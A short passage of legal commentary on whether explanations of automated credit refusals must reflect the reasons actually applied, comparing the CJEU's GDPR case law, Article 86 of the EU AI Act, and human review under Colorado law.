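The strongest wording on faithfulness, "actually applied", comes from the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR, not from the regulation's text. Article 86 of the AI Act has no equivalent phrase. A lender might try to satisfy it by listing a late payment among the "main elements" of a refusal that really depended on a scan. That explanation should not be enough, because the CJEU has already held that "meaningful" information under the GDPR must describe what the company really did, and it would be odd if "meaningful" required less in the AI Act.

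In Colorado, much may depend on what the human reviewer can check. A reviewer who sees only the applicant's 170 points and the lender's policy, and cannot rerun the applicant's file, will confirm the refusal and leave the false reasons uncorrected.
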